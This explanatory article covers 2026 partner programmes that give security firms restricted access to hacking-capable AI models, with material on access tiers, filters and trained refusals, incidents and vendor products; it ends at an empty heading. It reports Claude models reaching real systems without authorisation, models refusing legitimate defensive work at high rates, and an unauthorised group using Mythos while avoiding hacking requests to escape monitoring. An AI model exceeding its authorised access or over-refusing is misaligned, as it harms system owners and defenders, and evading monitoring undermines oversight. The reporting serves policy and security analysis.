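# Partner programmes that put restricted cyber models into commercial security products: access control and accountability

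## Who is in the chain, and what restricted access means

In a partner programme for restricted cyber models, an AI developer limits who may use its models with the strongest hacking skills but lets a security company build products or services on them. The security company's customers get a result, such as a software patch or a test report, but never the model. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up such programmes during 2026. They had first given vetted defenders access to restricted models through schemes called Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) and Project Glasswing (Anthropic).

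### The parties

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. On October 8, 2026, TrustedSec, a firm that sells such tests, announced that it planned to use OpenAI's restricted models in its consulting work, where OpenAI approves. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the approved partner, so a client that buys one of these tests may not use the model itself.

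The developer trained the model and decides who may use it, for what work and with which safeguards. It can often also see what passes through the model, though how much varies. Anthropic keeps data from its restricted Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is also preparing a system that automatically monitors prompts and replies while they stay in the user's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some approved organisations with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep those agreements.

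A cloud host may sit between the developer and the partner. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists an earlier Anthropic model as a "gated research preview", with priority for defensive work. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos 5* lists that model's successor as available to a small vetted group. The host supplies the computers, but on Microsoft's platform the model's provider chooses how customers can deploy it. The hosting terms determine how much of the prompts the host may read or keep.

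The partner sees more than anyone else. Its staff write the prompts, read the replies, and see the customer's systems and the weaknesses in them. They agree the authorised scope with the customer, meaning which systems they may test and what actions they may take, and they review the findings before anyone acts on them. The customer sees those findings, and its main control is over the scope.

A customer can only authorise tests on what it owns, but its network usually connects to systems owned by others. The last party in the chain is therefore an outsider, such as a supplier whose server is connected to the client's network, who has not agreed to the test and does not see it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfiguration in another firm's test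 environment gave them internet access. Those models were being evaluated with their cyber safeguards deliberately off, and were not working for a paying client. But a partner's penetration test can also combine reduced safeguards with a live network, which puts outsiders at risk. Which of the other parties would be liable for the damage is a separate legal question.

### One analysis, two uses

Developers restrict these models because hacking skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. A flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, shows how close the two uses are. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company examined V8 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model trained for security work. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become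 an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler might assume the position was valid and omit the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects.

OpenAI reported the flaw and Google fixed it. To write the fix, Google's engineers needed to know which check was missing and what could happen without it. An attacker would need to know the same two things. Their work would differ only at the last step, when the engineers write a patch and the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Even this difference doesn't always hold, because defenders often write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious or whether a patch has closed it.

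### Direct and embedded access

A user with direct access writes prompts to the model and reads its replies. With embedded access, the user works through a product that sets the task and controls which output the user sees. The strictest form is an output-only integration, in which the user gets a defined result and cannot prompt the model.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this. The company considers the riskiest situation to be one where a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work. It considers the risk much lower with a tool that only returns suggested patches, because the user has nowhere to type a request for an exploit. That is plausible, but the argument rests on the tool's design, and the post includes no measurement of the difference in risk.

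The scheme suits penetration tests less well than patches. The client is paying partly for evidence that someone can exploit a flaw, and that evidence may be dangerous in the wrong hands. The partner's staff usually carry out these tests as a managed service. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* says that partner teams stay "hands-on-keyboard" and "customers receive the outcome". The partner's staff therefore still have direct access to the model, and the protection depends on how well the partner controls its people and accounts.

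### Filters and trained refusals

Two mechanisms can stop a model from helping with a request. A system-level safeguard is a filter outside the model, often a smaller program called a classifier, that screens requests or replies and can block them. A trained refusal is the model's own learned tendency to decline. A developer can switch a filter off for one approved account and leave it on for everyone else. Trained refusals remain after that, and the developer generally has to train the model further to reduce them.

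OpenAI measured the two separately in August 2026, when it introduced new access levels under its Daybreak programme. In its internal test, models received requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and were scored on the share they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with its filters on. At the Daybreak Blue level, which removes the filters, the same model completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on Sol with further training and available at the Daybreak Red level, completed 95.0%. An earlier restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

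On these requests, removing the filters made almost no difference, and nearly all of the restriction came from the model's training. This result can't be generalised to all requests, because OpenAI picked ones at the dangerous end and acknowledges that its filters also block more ordinary, legitimate defensive work. A high completion rate also doesn't mean greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a separate test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports.

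Two demonstrations in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrate the difference. A user first asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. By default, either a filter flags the conversation or GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit. The user then asks for an attack on a live target. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

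"Restricted model" can mean two things. OpenAI's cyber models have had their own training. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to the public. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, which doesn't have those limits.

### Why developers began checking identity

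If attackers and defenders ask the same questions, a developer that blocks dangerous topics will block both. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused defenders, using 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models tested, all from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), together refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague and unhelpful answers as refusals.

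The models refused most often on the tasks where defenders most needed help. They turned down 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in advance) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other prompts. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals, a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning worked well, while the presence of offensive terms and claims of authorisation did little better than chance. The models had apparently learned to refuse anything close in meaning to harmful material, which includes much defensive work.

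The models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised, with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of the rest. Some of that gap could come from students explaining themselves more when the task was sensitive. But when the researchers reworded the refused type of prompt to remove the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement itself caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues think that the models may have linked such claims with attackers, who often pose as security researchers.

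The models in that study are now old, and their refusal rates are out of date. But in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

Anyone can type a claim into a prompt, so it is weak evidence of who is typing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in, and the wording alone doesn't show which. OpenAI therefore looked for evidence outside the conversation. Under the scheme that followed, applicants prove their identity and describe their professional work. Daybreak adds account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys, physical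 devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse. A developer also needs to know more than a user's identity, because a qualified tester with a verified account can still target a system whose owner never agreed to the test. In its May post, OpenAI said it wanted more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. When a partner runs the model for a customer, the partner is best placed to check both.

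### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out the idea of "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), before any of these programmes existed. The strategy shapes who gets advanced cyber capabilities so as to favour defenders over attackers. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who worked on the report, later wrote that they had coined the term there. Earlier work on "structured access", including a proposal by Bucknall and Trager for independent researchers, looked at ways to let outsiders use or study a model under controlled conditions.

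The report describes three approaches along a scale:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps by releasing the model openly, and may add discounts or early access to encourage defenders to use them.
- **Manage Access** is for the middle of the scale. The developer checks who its users are and gives different groups different permissions. In the report's example, major security vendors and software suppliers get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and researchers can develop an exploit to prove that a flaw exists, but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary, guarded version.
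- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let a poorly resourced hacker operate like a nation-state. Only a few carefully vetted defenders get in. At the extreme, nobody does except the developer and governments.

The choice among them depends on the model, the defender and the goal. To rate the model, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a UK AI Security Institute scale that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and advises developers to use the model's highest score in any area. A defender's level combines its maturity (its ability to use the model securely) with how much other people depend on it. If the goal is to reduce flaws in widely used open-source software, for example, the researchers and programmers who work on that software get higher priority.

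The report argues that developers should find some way to put defenders ahead under every approach on the scale, even the strictest, because restriction never fully works. Attackers can use open models that are not far behind the best, steal an advanced model, or build their own. If defenders have nothing comparable in the meantime, they become steadily more exposed, which the report calls an "offensive overhang".

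The rule seems hard to follow when a model is too dangerous to share. The report's solution, "High-Capability Adversarial Testing as a Service", closely resembles the penetration test described above. The model's owner, perhaps a government, keeps the model and itself carries out simulated attacks for important organisations, which receive the lessons but not the model. However, the operator may need access to highly sensitive systems, and the price could exclude the organisations that need help most. The programmes of 2026 instead gave much of this work to commercial security firms, which already had the customers and trained staff but also became one more place where a restricted model could be misused or stolen.

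By June 2026, the originators of the idea were worried that developers had adopted only half of it. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argued that restricting a model buys time, but that open models had tended to trail the best by about eight months. They also argued that hospitals and water utilities could do little with raw access to a model and needed finished tools and people to install them. They suggested putting the strongest models into the products of security providers that already served such organisations, as one way to reach many of them quickly.

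## Early 2026: restricted models lent to security firms

In the first two programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic lent restricted models to organisations they had vetted, including several large security vendors. Much of the early work was finding flaws in those organisations' own software, and neither programme put the models into anyone's products. OpenAI started in February 2026 with an identity check open to any security worker, and Anthropic started in April with a list of companies it had chosen.

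### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's best model for security work at the time was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model protected by trained refusals and classifiers. The company expected these safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work while it adjusted them, and it set up the pilot so that verified defenders could avoid this.

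According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals could verify their identity on a web page, while companies could ask an OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Approved users worked with the same models as before but ran into fewer blocks. Researchers who needed something more permissive could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. Approved users still had to follow the ordinary rules, which forbid stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

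OpenAI also set aside $10 million in model usage credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which check the outside code that companies build into their software, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which combine AI models with human vulnerability researchers.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, published on April 14, 2026, announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers. Members willing to prove more about themselves could ask for a higher tier, and the highest gave access to a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This was a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work and to reverse-engineer binaries, the compiled programs that computers run. Security staff often have to judge whether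 a binary contains malware or a flaw without seeing its source code.

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that they might not be able to use it with zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no record of prompts and replies. It had the same concern about developers who use its models through another company's platform, because it may see less of who the user is, what system they are working on and why. Much the same problem arises when a customer uses a model inside a security vendor's product, so the problem predates such products.

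Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed the first 17 participants. Seven were banks, seven were companies that sell security products or services (Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler), and the other three were BlackRock, NVIDIA and Oracle. OpenAI did not say which tier each had reached. It had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards. At launch, OpenAI had not been offering the model to US agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

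OpenAI presented this as a matter of principle. It wanted objective checks, automated where possible, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower approach. The contrast holds for the lower tiers, which were open to anyone who passed the checks, but it is weaker for the top tier, where OpenAI also began by choosing a limited group.

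By May the programme had three levels of access, built around a newer model, GPT-5.5. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders had fewer blocks for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, and OpenAI recommended this level for most security teams. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for jobs that still ran into refusals, such as penetration tests. OpenAI released it in a limited preview on May 7 to defenders of critical infrastructure. It differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refused fewer requests. OpenAI had not tried to make it much more skilled and did not expect it to score higher on every test.

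OpenAI tightened its account rules as its models became more permissive. From June 1, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which adds login protections designed to resist phishing. An organisation could instead attest that its own single sign-on system had such protection. With a large security vendor, OpenAI would therefore be relying partly on the vendor's word about how well it protected its staff accounts.

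OpenAI also explained in May that it wanted to work with security vendors because a vendor can turn one discovery into protection for many customers. If a researcher finds a flaw in a popular web framework, for example, firms that check software components can keep the vulnerable version out of new products, and firms that monitor networks can look for signs that someone is exploiting it. Network providers can block likely attacks with firewall rules until their customers install the patch. OpenAI named Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne, Snyk and others as partners in this work. Customers would benefit from a better rule or a faster alert, but OpenAI was still describing a trial, in which partners helped it learn how the models' skills translate into protection. It first let partners sell services run on its restricted models in August, under Daybreak.

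### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not think it could safely release. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and reported that it had found thousands of severe flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it.

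Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, and it intended to test them on a less capable model. In the meantime, it would give Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many other people depend on.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and AWS; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Five of the launch partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) appeared on OpenAI's list nine days later, which put them in both programmes.

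Anthropic expected the partners to concentrate on four kinds of work:

- looking for vulnerabilities in code they held themselves
- testing binaries without reference to the source code
- securing endpoints, meaning devices such as laptops and servers
- penetration testing

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the research preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

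Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, whose volunteers would have to handle many of the reports. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

### Lent for the partners' own systems

Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses "in their foundational systems". Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, but they took part mainly as software makers with their own bugs to fix. Their customers benefited from patches to products they already owned. The programme's published terms did not mention vendors running the model on customers' networks for a fee or building it into products for sale.

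Partners found some other uses. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, though here too the bank was protecting its own business.

Lending the model in this way made sense as a first step, because a flaw fixed in Windows or the Linux kernel is fixed for everyone who installs the update. It did much less for organisations that struggle to install updates. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo for the US government, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt shared Ee and Kraprayoon's worry that raw access is not enough, and added that a hospital or a power company often cannot stop its systems to install every patch. Faster discovery can hurt such operators by adding to the known flaws they have not dealt with. They need to know which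 flaws matter and what to do when they can't patch.

The memo also estimated that Mythos Preview was about 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. At that price, many organisations couldn't afford continuous automated defence even if a developer gave them access. The cost could also limit the security service providers that might otherwise serve them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wanted the federal government to lead the effort, partly because it has classified threat intelligence that developers lack. Their diagnosis doesn't depend on federal leadership, though, and the programmes that followed in the second half of the year relied mostly on commercial providers.

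### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published its first results in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) on May 22, about six weeks after the launch. The post contains two large counts that are easy to confuse.

About 50 partner organisations had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software, roughly 200 each on average. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's delivery network, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, or whether people had checked how severe each one was.

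There are some signs that fixes followed. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's figure is smaller than the headline one but more informative, because it counts vulnerabilities that have been fixed.

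The second count comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Here the company published each step, and the numbers shrink quickly:

| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by an outside security firm or by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those assessed, real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Of those assessed, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
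| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers without a prior assessment, so the rows are not strict subsets of one another.)

About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, but the model was less reliable about severity. Reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical. If the partners' count of 10,000 is based on the model's own severity ratings, it may be too high for the same reason.

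Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The share was about 6% for flaws of every severity, based on the Cloud Security Alliance's count of 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 confirmed patches. The Alliance, an industry association, treated those reports as part of the partners' 10,000, but they belong to the separate open-source scan.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and the usual convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the count may miss patches. Many maintainers, often volunteers, also had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched.

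In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

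He had a point about the details. Nobody outside could check the 10,000, although Anthropic had good reason not to describe unpatched flaws. His last claim is harder to accept, at least for the model's wider hacking skill. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and XBOW, which makes automated penetration tests, reported a significant improvement over all existing models on its own test. Any lead was brief, however. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt noted that within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was scoring close to Mythos on cyber tests.

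In July, the security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) reported finding more than 2,400 "vulnerability findings" across 43 products within days, or about 56 per product. It had used frontier models including Mythos Preview and models from OpenAI's programme, so the total cannot be attributed to either developer's models alone. CrowdStrike did not say how severe the findings were or how many it had fixed, and a "finding" may not be a confirmed flaw.

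CrowdStrike said that much depends on the software around the model, which it calls a harness. The harness controls what the model can see and do, and how its conclusions are checked. In CrowdStrike's tests of vulnerability research, a generic setup produced false alarms close to 80% of the time. With CrowdStrike's own harness and the same class of models, the rate was about 20%. CrowdStrike measured this itself and has an interest in the result, but a gap of that size would help explain why a customer might prefer a vendor's product to direct access, since staff using the generic setup would spend most of their time on flaws that don't exist.

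### Permission to share findings

At first, Glasswing partners could not tell outsiders what they had found. Anthropic said the partners had pressed for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target known members. As a result, a large hospital with access to Mythos Preview could not warn a small one that used the same software.

Anthropic changed the terms in May. Quartz, drawing on Reuters, reported that partners could now say they were members and could share findings, tools, code and working methods at their own discretion with regulators, industry bodies, open-source maintainers or the public. They had to follow the normal rules of responsible disclosure, which give a software maker time to issue a patch before anyone publishes details that an attacker could use.

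The hospital example comes from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, who wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask for such a change. His letter also urged OpenAI to make sure members of its own programme could share what they found. His office's press release of May 18, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), presents the change as a response to the letter. But according to Quartz, Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before Gottheimer wrote, which suggests otherwise. Other people had been pressing for the same change, and the company may already have decided to make it.

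The new terms mattered more to security vendors than to most members, because vendors sell knowledge of threats as part of their business. A vendor could now share the tools it had written and what it had learned from working with Mythos Preview with outsiders, but access to the model remained limited to the programme. Cisco published the specification for the system it used to evaluate code so that other defenders could build something similar.

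### From 50 organisations to 200

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new members were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic described many of the new members as "vendors", but it used the word for any company or nonprofit that maintains code on which others rely, so these vendors were not necessarily security firms.

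Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. The announcement did not list those requirements, so it is hard to judge how demanding they were.

By then, many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check new software before release, which addresses the backlog more directly than further searching. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals, far more than the two hundred partners, would eventually need access to the best tools. The company planned to admit more members and expand its Cyber Verification Program. It moved the Glasswing members into that program in October.

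### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

By the time of this expansion, people without Anthropic's approval had already used the model. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day of the announcement. The story relied on documents and one anonymous source familiar with the matter. According to a longer extract in beSpacific's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, and said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

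One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. According to the report, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined this person's access with information leaked from another company. The group doesn't seem to have needed advanced hacking skills.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. The statement did not say how the group had got in or how many people were involved. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, a report from the news agency AFP, these contractors help Anthropic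 develop its models. Glasswing partners have a different role, and none of the accounts blamed a partner.

The group seems to have used Mythos Preview regularly, but for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Its members said they were motivated by curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but there is only the source's word for how the group had used it over the previous two weeks.

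The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. Monitoring that looks mainly for dangerous requests will miss an unauthorised user who asks for a simple website. To notice such a user, a developer has to check who is using the account and from where. In this case, the account belonged to a contractor. Anthropic's statement referred only to "a report" of the access, so it is unclear whether the company had noticed anything before journalists asked.

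During Anthropic's investigation, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had shut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, and those questions still have no public answer.

The incident did less damage than theft of the model would have. Partners and contractors use Mythos Preview over a network, on computers that Anthropic or a cloud host controls, so Anthropic can close a compromised account. It could not stop someone who had copied the model from using it.

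### The arithmetic of many access holders

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He told Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also claimed that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easy this leak had been. His point about numbers is sound, though, and a short calculation shows how strong the effect is.

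Suppose that each organisation with access has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, and that what happens at one has no bearing on the others. Each then has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each organisation, and the chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation has the same independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The expected number of leaks rises from one every two years to two a year.

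By the same formula, security requirements would have to cut the risk at each member from 1% to about 0.25% to keep the overall chance at 39% as a programme grew from 50 members to 200. Anthropic did make the new members meet security requirements, but outsiders cannot tell whether these were enough without knowing what they were and how safe the first 50 members had been.

The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measured rate. The risk will also vary between members, such as a bank with a large security department and a small nonprofit. A company that gives the model to 500 employees has more ways to lose control of it than one that gives it to five.

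The formula's bigger simplification is to treat leaks at different members as independent. Organisations in these programmes share cloud hosts, login systems and contractors, and all of them depend on the developer. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt similarly wrote that the security of restricted access depends on the developer's infrastructure and the contractors who support it, as well as on each partner. When members share risks, their leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where the only possible cause is a fault at one supplier that every member uses, the yearly chance of a leak stays at 1% whether there are 50 members or 200, but a leak exposes them all. If each member's risk stays at 1%, shared causes make the formula overstate the chance of at least one leak and understate how bad a leak could be.

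The formula can also err in the other direction, because it includes only the organisations someone thought to count. The access in April came through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and a calculation based on the list of Glasswing partners would have left that contractor out.

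## April and May 2026: security products built on public models

While Glasswing members tested Mythos Preview on their own software, security vendors began selling products and services built on Claude Opus, which anyone could pay to use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), published on April 30, CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz were putting Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, into their tools. Five consulting firms, including Accenture and Deloitte, were helping organisations install Claude-based security systems.

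Customers could buy the model itself, so these products did not have to restrict access to it. Vendors could decide for commercial reasons how much control to give their customers, and their choices differed widely. Opus 4.7 still had filters that blocked requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk hacking. Organisations whose legitimate work set off the filters could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had both joined by the end of April.

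Anthropic also competed with security companies. On April 30 it released Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and proposes patches. When an early version appeared in February, CrowdStrike's shares fell 8% and those of JFrog, which sells tools for software developers, fell 25%, according to Resilient Cyber, an industry newsletter. By the end of April, Palo Alto Networks was using Claude Security in one of its own services.

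### Three designs

Wiz's Red Agent, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense and CrowdStrike's AgentWorks all used Opus, but customers had very different amounts of control over it in each product.

| | Wiz Red Agent | Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense | CrowdStrike AgentWorks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | Wiz's software, using an inventory of the customer's systems | Palo Alto Networks' consultants | The customer |
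| What the customer can type | No prompts; the customer switches the scans on | No prompts; the customer deals with the consultants | The agent's instructions, in plain language |
| What the model works on | Website code, descriptions of interfaces, replies from live servers | The customer's code and information about its systems | Security data, files and tools that the customer selects |
| What comes back | Flaws, with proof that an attack works | A ranked list of weaknesses and a plan for fixing them | Whatever output the customer defines |
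| Where a person approves | After the test, when deciding on a fix | When consultants check the findings | Wherever the customer adds an approval step |

#### Wiz Red Agent

Wiz, which sells software that monitors companies' cloud systems, opened Red Agent to customers as a public preview on April 22 (Wiz, 2026). The agent continuously attacks a customer's websites and APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange data) and reports the flaws it exploits. It uses Opus "among other models", according to Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus*.

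Wiz's platform already examines the disks, settings and running software in a customer's cloud accounts, and Red Agent takes its targets from the resulting inventory. It also crawls websites for undocumented interfaces. For each target, the agent works out what the interface is meant to do, sends a request that might misuse it, and uses the reply to choose the next request.

In one of Wiz's examples, the agent targeted an online community open only to logged-in members. It read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found the addresses of an internal API. The server refused the agent's first request because the request lacked a tenant ID, the identifier for one organisation's area on a shared platform. The agent found the ID in the public login page and worked out from the site's code how to send it. The server then returned the full member list. The scan took five minutes.

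The customer receives each finding with proof that the attack works and an estimate of its importance. A second Wiz product, Green Agent, suggests who should fix the flaw and how. Wiz does not describe anyone approving individual attacks beforehand, and nobody could at the pace it reports, about 900 systems an hour.

This is close to an output-only integration, but the output is more dangerous than a patch because it shows the reader how to break in. The main protection is that the system normally belongs to the reader. Wiz can examine the inside of a cloud account only if someone who controls the account has connected it, which is much better evidence of authorisation than a user's claim in a prompt. Building the scope automatically also catches systems that people forget. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* describes a developer who leaves a test chatbot online. Red Agent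 could find the chatbot's web address, trick it and reach the company's stored files, even though nobody had listed it for testing.

The design does less to limit the agent's own actions. An attack on a live system can return real people's data. In the community example, the agent retrieved thousands of member records, and in another example it extracted names and addresses from a database behind a chatbot. Since the agent chooses its next step based on the server's replies, some of this data presumably passes through the model.

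Some tests also involve systems the customer does not own. In the community example, the agent checked whether the same method would open other organisations' areas of the platform. When Red Agent later became generally available, Wiz described a feature that tries passwords and keys leaked on public websites on the outside services they belong to, to see what they unlock. Wiz calls these checks safe and non-disruptive, but the outside service may not have agreed to them.

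#### Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense

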